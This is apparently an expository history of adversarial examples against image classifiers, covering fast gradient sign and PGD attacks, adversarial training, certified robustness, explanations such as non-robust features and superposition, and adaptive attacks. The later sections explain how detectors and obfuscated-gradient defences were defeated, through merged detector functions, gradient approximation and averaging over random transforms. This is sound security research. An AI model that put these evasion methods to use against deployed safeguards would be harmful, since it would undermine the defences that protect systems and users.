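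Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. The idea made sense for studying stability, but an attacker who can make larger changes has good reason to make them. Biggio and colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that a defender can move the threshold slightly to stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary. Small changes are also a poor choice for an attacker who is unsure where the boundary is, as the transfer results show.

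Biggio and Roli add that finding the smallest changes that fool a classifier informs a tester only about the average case. Suppose these changes have sizes 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 for five images. An attacker limited to changes of size 3 fools the classifier on four of the five, although the average of 4 might suggest that the classifier is fairly safe at that limit. A security evaluation curve would show the four failures immediately.

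This last argument is weaker than the others. Anyone with the full list of distances can draw the curve for a white-box attacker by counting how many fall within each budget. The list is no help with an attacker who uses a substitute model, because he needs some margin for error. Biggio and Roli write that the curve assures the designer of a maximum loss of performance for a given amount of noise, but this holds only if the attack finds the worst change. Without the extra term, the 2013 attack would have produced a curve that made easily evaded neural networks look secure.

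### Too linear to be safe

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet close to almost every image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear.

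Their argument begins with a linear score w·x. Changing the input by η changes the score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to change every one by exactly ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by

εmn

For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every input changes by 1/255, a single grey level. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 0.015. Suppose a score of −2 means the model gives "ostrich" a probability of 12 percent. The chosen change raises this to 98 percent, while the random one leaves it at 12 percent. The two changes are the same size in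 both L-infinity and L2 distance.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them behave as if they nearly were. Many use units whose output is made of straight-line pieces, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack on a linear approximation to work on the real network. If J is the loss for the correct label y and θ stands for the network's parameters, the attack is a single step:

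η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

They named this the **fast gradient sign method**. The earlier example, in which the score is the product of two features, shows how the approximation gets worse as the step grows. Based on the gradient at (2, 5), lowering both features by 0.1 should reduce the score from 10 to 9.30, and the true value is 1.9 × 4.9 = 9.31. If both features are lowered by 1, the estimate is 3 and the true value is 4. The method works if a network's score stays close to the straight-line estimate over a distance of ε.

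| Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network, small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits, whose pixels are essentially either ink or no ink. They also show a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled differently after each pixel shifted by about one grey level.

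The method sets a limit on the change and makes the loss as large as it can within that limit, so it belongs with the second definition. It looks very different from the PDF attack because the two papers measure change differently. Biggio and colleagues limited the total number of added keywords, and under such a limit the best attack on a linear classifier puts all the change into the feature with the most useful weight. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately, so their attack changes every pixel.

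The linear account also offers to explain transfer. On this account, adversarial examples lie in a broad region on one side of the image, and any sufficiently large change that points roughly along the gradient reaches it. Different networks learn similar weights from similar data, so their regions overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with examples made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also got one wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 percent of the time. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3 percent. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

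"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" combined twelve networks into an ensemble to test whether their individual quirks would average out. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 percent of examples made to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9 percent of examples made to fool just one of them.

The one-step attack also took little enough computation to use during training. After adversarial training, the deep digit network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though the network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent. This fits the calculation above, since random changes barely move the score and so rarely produce a difficult example.

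Goodfellow and colleagues list RBF networks as resistant to adversarial examples because these networks have low confidence when they are wrong. Their RBF network misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent, against 60.6 percent on ordinary digits. Their claim is therefore only superficially similar to Šrndić and Laskov's guess about nonlinear classifiers. Whether low confidence helps depends on what the system does with unfamiliar inputs. If a malware detector flags only files close to known malware, an attacker just has to make a file that differs enough from them. If it accepts only files close to known harmless ones, the attacker has to make a file that resembles those and still contains a working attack. Biggio and colleagues recommended the second design, but expected it to cause more false alarms.

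### Objections to the linear account

A shift of 5.9 is large only if ordinary scores are small. Suppose one class consists of plain light images, with every pixel at 0.75, and the other of plain dark images, with every pixel at 0.25. A linear classifier with a weight of 0.01 on every pixel and a threshold at medium grey gives a light image a score of 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 376. Moving every pixel by one grey level shifts that score by 5.9, which is too little to change the label. To change it, the attacker has to turn the whole image medium grey, however many pixels it has. A large number of inputs is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The weights must also make the score highly sensitive to patterns that barely vary between real images.

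Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised this kind of objection in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They found the formal argument unconvincing and showed that linear models do not have the problem on some classes of images. They added that the altered digits that fool a linear classifier look very different from the altered photographs that fool GoogLeNet, so one explanation may not cover both.

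Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and that the classifier's boundary can lie at a shallow angle to that part. For example, images might have two pixels, a and b, with b always 0 in real images. One class has a = 1 and the other has a = −1. The boundary a = 0 separates them and is 1 unit away from each. The boundary a + 10b = 0 also separates them but is only about 0.1 away, because the attacker can change b. Both boundaries fit the training data equally well, but a penalty on large weights favors the first, because the second has a weight of 10 on b. Tanay and Griffin found that with very little penalty the boundary tilts to overfit the training data, which makes strong adversarial examples possible, while a very heavy penalty keeps them to a minimum. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers were likewise harder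 to fool when the penalty was heavier.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes add up when a model has certain kinds of weights, and Tanay and Griffin explain why training might produce such weights. They disagree mainly about overfitting. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, places the tilting view closer to Szegedy and colleagues' original explanation and says that Tanay and Griffin thought overfitting might be responsible. But if each network merely overfitted its own training images, networks trained on separate halves of the data should tilt in unrelated directions. Transfer rates of 22 to 50 percent between such networks suggest that much of the tilt comes from something the halves share.

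Results on larger photographs raise another difficulty for the linear account. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step attack caused error rates of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for values of ε from 2 to 32 grey levels. If the network were close to linear over that range, a change 16 times as large would shift its scores 16 times as far, and the error rate should approach 100 percent. The near-constant rate suggests that the gradient at the original image is a good guide only for small changes. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors avoided this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

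## How deep learning made small image changes the standard problem

After 2014, much of the research on adversarial examples settled on a single problem. An attacker takes an image that a classifier gets right and may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, and the classifier should still get it right whatever he does. A classifier f has **norm-bounded robustness** at an image x with the label y if

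f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a measure of size, such as L-infinity or L2, and ε is the largest size allowed for the change. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it meets this condition.

Nobody can check the condition by trying every x′. Each image in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, it can take 17 values, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions of one photograph. Researchers instead run an attack. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

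### Training against the worst case

The standard formulation of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They write S for the set of changes the attacker may make, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, and look for

min over θ of: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner problem, the attack, is to find the change δ that maximizes the loss. The outer problem, training, is to find the weights that minimize this worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Globerson and Roweis's 2006 spam filter had the same structure, with an adversary who deletes the K most useful features.

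Suppose that each input to a classifier has two features. The first, u, is 1 or −1 and matches the sign of the correct label 90 percent of the time. The second, v, is only 0.1 or −0.1 but always matches. Ordinary training can reach 100 percent accuracy by using v. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of v in every input, which reduces that accuracy to zero. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of u, so a classifier that uses only u stays 90 percent accurate. Training against the attack therefore favours u, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 100 to 90 percent.

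For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. For a deep network, the loss has many local peaks, and Mądry and colleagues search for a high one with **projected gradient descent** (PGD), which takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, like the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. Their adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each pixel by a random amount of up to 8 grey levels.
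2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Update the network's weights on the altered images, with the original labels.

Each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

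Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the last step. It implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input shows how to change the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because the networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. In the experiments, though, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

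Mądry and colleagues also tried training with the one-step fast gradient sign method. When ε was large, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images this method produces, and PGD still defeated it. The improvement Goodfellow and colleagues had reported from adversarial training was against one-step attacks, so it may not have carried over to stronger ones.

Network size also mattered. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted images around each point, which can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer for every image.

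With ordinary training, their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy after adversarial training. These results are from 2017, and later networks have done considerably better.

| Attack (up to 8 grey levels per pixel) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
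| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 results "still far from satisfactory". They did better on handwritten digits, where their network kept 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", published code, and challenged other researchers to break their networks.

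They also described a low worst-case loss as a guarantee that no permitted attack would work. This is true by definition, but PGD only estimates the worst case. To test this estimate, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find a much higher loss, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. PGD's settings also made some difference. On the digits, going from 40 steps and one starting point to 100 steps and 20 starting points reduced accuracy from 93.2 to 89.3 percent.

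An earlier defence shows how misleading a weak attack can be. Its designers tested it only against one-step attacks and, as Mądry and colleagues note, reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier could be that robust, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. Many other defences from these years failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

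### Proving that no attack exists

The alternative is to prove that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer. Robustness backed by such a proof is called **certified robustness**. Joseph and colleagues had called for provable guarantees in their 2013 manifesto. The limit that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet could in principle have provided one, but it was far too loose to be useful.

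Randomised smoothing is one way to get it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a well-known version in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose f says "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half. Then g also says "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of

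R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number for which a normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.9, it is about 1.28.

The formula comes from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a cloud centred on the image. If the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and lies 1.28σ from the centre, 10 percent of the cloud is beyond it. "Cat" keeps its majority until an attacker has moved the image 1.28σ straight towards the boundary, which puts half of the cloud on the other side. One can prove that no other shape of boundary with 10 percent of the cloud beyond it lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

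In practice g can only estimate p. If f classifies 940 of 1,000 noisy copies as "cat", one can be more than 99.9 percent confident that p is above 0.9. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the certified distance is then 0.32 for any attack. A change of this size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by only about 1.5 grey levels. The certificate therefore covers much less than the 8 levels per pixel in Mądry and colleagues' tests, although it covers larger changes to a few pixels.

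Smoothing also needs many runs of f for each image, and f has to recognise very noisy pictures, which usually reduces accuracy on clean ones. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The share of test images that g classifies correctly and certifies up to a distance ε is a lower limit on its robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, while an attack gives an upper limit.

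### Why the problem suited machine-learning researchers

The problem probably became popular partly because it was easy to start working on. Lowd and Meek had needed 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, whereas anyone could download the image dataset CIFAR-10. Security researchers also had to decide how undesirable each change would be to a spammer, or which parts of a malicious file the attacker could alter without breaking it. With images, a single limit, ε, on the size of the change replaced these decisions, and any set of permitted pixel values is still an image.

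Researchers could also report accuracy at a given ε as a single number and compare it with other researchers' results. Machine learning usually measures progress this way, and doing so requires no security application. Mądry and colleagues mention self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection in their introduction, but all their experiments use digits and small photographs. They acknowledge that L-infinity is a limited measure of whether two images look alike and call for better ones. A better measure of similarity would still not show whether a real attacker would keep to such a limit.

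The problem also appealed to researchers with no interest in attackers. Mądry and colleagues remark that, apart from the security implications, adversarial examples show that networks do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. Researchers studying what networks learn instead could use these examples as evidence.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

The most influential explanation for adversarial examples came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that help identify the object but that tiny changes to the image can reverse. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves accuracy, including patterns that people cannot see or would not recognise.

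"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. In the example with u and v, the average for u is 0.8, which falls to 0.6 under attack. The average for the scaled version of v is 1, which falls to −1. So v is useful but not robust, and under attack it points to the wrong class every time.

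To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog, for example, just enough that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They picked each new class at random in one version of the experiment and based it on the original class in another, so that every dog became a cat, for example.

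| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class depends on old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 percent accuracy. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned what the dogs in its training data looked like would classify a real dog as a cat. To classify the real photographs correctly, the tested network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

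In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each photograph, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network produced similar features for both in its second-to-last layer, which feeds the final decision. A new network trained on the adjusted images was fairly robust, even without adversarial training. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

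This account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images. The types that learned most from these images also misclassified adversarial examples from the original network most often.

### Replies

The experiment may overstate how much the network learned from fragile patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He calculated that, in the version with random classes, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percent accuracy out of the 88 percent achieved. These traces can't easily explain the result of the other version, where the robust features in the training images point to the wrong class.

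Another objection is that the definition is too broad. In the two-pixel example of a tilted boundary, the quantity a + 10b is useful, and a small change to b reverses it, so it meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Yet b is 0 in every real image, so it contains no information about the class. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) argued that one can construct a similar feature for any robust feature, which makes the definition empty. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such cases but say that their experiment rules them out. If the alterations changed only b, the new network would learn to rely on b, which would not help it classify real images.

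Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples are errors specific to one network. He altered images to fool a target network while ten other networks still recognised the original class. With changes of up to 8 grey levels, his examples fooled a newly trained network 0.8 percent of the time, while ordinary PGD examples fooled it 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on his examples classified 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for one trained on PGD examples.

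Another of his tests used images that were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10 percent of them. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network was still robust after one pass through the data, but when he trained it until it fitted 99.9 percent of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples even when the data contain no fragile patterns, as Tanay and Griffin had suggested.

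Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and a footnote in their original paper confirms this. They had claimed that fixing a network's errors would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as expected if shared patterns cause transfer. Both sides therefore agree that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which come from the blind spots of one set of weights.

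It is less clear what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. On this view, a network uses evidence more like what people use than the relabelling experiment suggests, but relies too heavily on details that are easy to alter.

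### Packing many features into few dimensions

A newer proposal attributes the weakness to how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions in which to store features, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can represent many more than 20 by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this **superposition**. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it might cause adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

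When features overlap, activating one slightly activates others. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with the feature "cat" by 0.05. If an ordinary image fully activates three of them, "cat" rises by 0.15, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.2. But an attacker who activates all hundred by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that many tiny changes to the pixels add up, but here the changes add up inside the network and can do so again at each layer.

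Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, because rare features seldom occur together and so can share units with less interference. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dropped when networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network.

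They had no direct way to measure or control superposition in ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The reconstruction should be less accurate when there is more superposition. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks raised it only to 128.

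This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small networks. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but Ilyas and colleagues' account seems to provide one. If adversarial training makes a network drop many fragile patterns, fewer features remain to be reconstructed, and losing those patterns could itself make the network robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes and that they cannot say how much it contributes.

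The two accounts are also partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis argue that a new network can learn from the altered images in the relabelling experiment because the alterations activate combinations of features that the original network uses. If they are right, making a network robust unavoidably reduces the number of features it can represent, because those features can no longer overlap. This would fit Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks have to be larger.

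### Counting the papers

The number of papers on adversarial examples rose quickly. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on ways to counter them in the two years before their 2017 survey. Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, linked to a fuller list of more than 1,000 papers. When he stopped updating the full list in September 2025, it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda group has continued it with a program that picks out similar preprints.

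| Source | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | About 2016 and 2017 | More than 150 |
| Carlini | All years to November 2019 | More than 1,000 |
| Carlini | All years to September 2025 | 13,697 |
| Waseda University | 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 |

Carlini's list grew by an average of about 2,200 papers a year between the two dates. The pace appears not to have slowed, judging by the Waseda figure, but the two lists may select papers slightly differently.

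The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning as a whole. Between 2019 and 2024, 8,984 articles had at least one author at a Chinese organisation and 6,064 had at least one at an American organisation. An article with authors in two countries counts for both, and some articles have no information about where their authors work. Over this period, Chinese output rose by 105 percent, American output fell by 9 percent, and Indian output rose by 395 percent to a total of 3,848 articles. American articles averaged 43.3 citations and Chinese articles 25.9, perhaps partly because more of the Chinese articles are recent.

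None of these sources compares the number of papers on evasion with the number on poisoning or attacks on privacy. NIST's count of references for the whole field, about 3,200 a year between 2021 and July 2024, allows a rough comparison. If Carlini's 2,200 a year were all about evasion, evasion would make up around two thirds of the field. The true share is probably lower, because Waseda University's list, which is meant to resemble Carlini's, also includes papers on backdoors, poisoned documents and prompts that get chatbots to break their rules.

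## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Many of these papers propose a defence, and the defences have a poor record. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty that passed peer review before later analysis showed they were ineffective. Often the designers had tested a defence only against existing attacks, and someone else then wrote a new attack for it.

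An **adaptive attack** is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Security researchers assumed that attackers would know the defence and adapt to it, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. This assumption reached deep learning largely through people with a background in computer security, above all Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley.

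### What a fixed test set misses

The Cagliari group simulated new attacks because a fixed test set contains only attacks that someone has already tried. Images that fool an undefended network also reveal little about a defended one, because they weren't chosen to fool the defended network. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state this as an informal theorem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*: for any attack, one can build a defence that blocks it but isn't robust.

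A classifier's average accuracy against each attack can overstate its robustness, even when the attacks are new. If one attack fools it on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 70, the classifier is 60 percent accurate against each attack but only 30 percent accurate against an attacker who uses whichever works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore suggest running many attacks and counting only the most successful one on each image.

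Athalye and colleagues also let an adaptive attacker design the attack after the defence is final, restricted only by the threat model. If the defence makes random choices, even a white-box attacker knows only their probabilities, not their outcomes. A defender may keep some things secret, but Athalye and colleagues think the attacker in any convincing threat model should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the network. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

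### Ten detectors

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Carlini and Wagner presented the work at AISec, the security researchers' regular workshop, and followed Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper in varying how much the attacker knows. The first attacker doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its type and how its designers trained it but has to develop the attack on a substitute detector.

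Two of the detectors were trained on examples of attacks. One was a digit classifier with an eleventh class for altered images, and the other was a separate network that classified images as altered or natural. Both caught about 98 percent of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about the detectors.

To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with eleven outputs. The first ten are the classifier's scores for the ten digits. The eleventh, which stands for "altered", is

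(d + 1) × (the highest of the ten scores)

where d is the detector's score, which is positive if it considers the image altered. Suppose the highest digit score is 10. If d is 0.2, the eleventh output is 12, which beats every digit. If d is −0.2, it is 8, and the digit wins. An attacker who gets this function to answer "7" has fooled both networks at once, and he can do it with an ordinary gradient attack. The attack worked every time. The average L2 change it needed was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier. For the eleven-class design it was 2.26.

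The choice of function matters a great deal because the attack has to balance the size of the change against progress towards the wrong answer. No balance works well if the measure of progress varies by several orders of magnitude, as a network's output probabilities do. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The altered CIFAR-10 photographs looked the same as the originals. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise features of particular attacks, rather than the intrinsic difference that researchers had believed separates adversarial examples from natural images.

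### Gradients that carry no information

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the group called **obfuscated gradients**, meaning that the design of the defence stops attackers from using the gradient to work out how to change an input. Biggio and colleagues had met a natural version of this problem in 2013, when the flat output of a neural network stopped their attack on a PDF detector.

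Some defences *shatter* the gradient with an operation that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, one for each tenth. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves all ten digits the same, so the gradient is zero. The attackers got around this by running the image through the real defence but computing the gradient as if the operation were a smooth function that resembles it.

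An attacker can get around a defence that rounds its inputs by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Suppose the defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the classifier multiplies the result by 3. At 0.64 the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the true gradient is zero. Ignoring the rounding gives a gradient of 3, so the attacker lowers the pixel to reduce the score. A step of 0.05 takes the pixel to 0.59, which still rounds to 0.6, so the score stays at 1.8. A second step takes it to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, and the score drops to 1.5.

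Other defences use randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so an attacker's change that worked at one size could fail at another. Its designers had tried an attack on a few fixed settings and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random settings and found changes that worked for nearly all of them.

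A gradient can also vanish in a long chain of computations. If each of 50 steps halves it, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains. One such chain is in PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace an image with a more typical one before classifying it. The attackers again replaced the whole chain with a simple approximation when computing the gradient.

The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients. The seventh, which used a generative adversarial network to clean up handwritten digits, kept 55 percent accuracy. The two remaining defences did not obfuscate gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The designers of a variant of that method had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16 percent accuracy. The new attacks did not contradict the claims made for either defence.

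Designers can often spot obfuscated gradients in their own results. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed the white-box check. Its designers reported 80 percent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 percent under a black-box attack that used adversarial examples made for a different network.

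### Attacks that did not fit the defence

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine learning conferences, taking only one for each idea, and reported on every one they chose. All thirteen were weaker than claimed, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. The attacks used only existing techniques, which were better chosen than those in the original tests.

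One of the thirteen defences compares a network's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Standard attacks produce images that fail this test. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change leaves the image just past the boundary between classes, where a little noise often changes the answer. An attack that makes the mistake as large as possible, such as PGD, leaves the network far more confident than it is about ordinary photographs, which also shows up in the comparison. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until the network gave it the same scores as a real photograph of another class. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4 percent of attacks, but the defence detected only 17 percent of the new ones, and none once the attackers also allowed for the noise.

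Some designers tested their defence with an attack that maximised the wrong quantity. One defence has a detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the detectors for cat, dog and ship output 5, 2 and 1 for a picture of a cat. If the attack raises all three by 4, the quantity it maximises goes from 2 to 6, but the defence still answers "cat" because that score is still the highest. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the lead of one wrong class over all the other classes, and tried each wrong class in turn. They at first expected this defence to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

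Other problems were more mundane. One defence passed its scores through the function log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing the function was enough for an attack to succeed. Another defence had been tested with its designers' own version of PGD, which left out the step that changes every pixel by the same amount, so the attack hardly changed the image when the network was confident.

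The table shows the accuracy of some of these defences against changes of up to about 8 grey levels per pixel. Athalye and colleagues attacked the first four, and Tramèr and colleagues the rest. The figures are for CIFAR-10, except those for random resizing, which are for ImageNet.

| Defence | Designers' attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
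| Random resizing | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the largest outputs of each layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

All four defences that include adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which achieved 47 percent. As with networks trained only on one-step attacks, the likely reason is that the training attacks were too weak, here because an extra component made them fail or because they aimed at the wrong target.

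### Routine tests and a public ranking

Researchers have tried to make good testing standard practice. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and seven others published guidelines that include checks such as running PGD for more steps and from more starting points. They also called for a plot of accuracy against the size of the change to the input, which is much the same as the Cagliari group's security evaluation curve.

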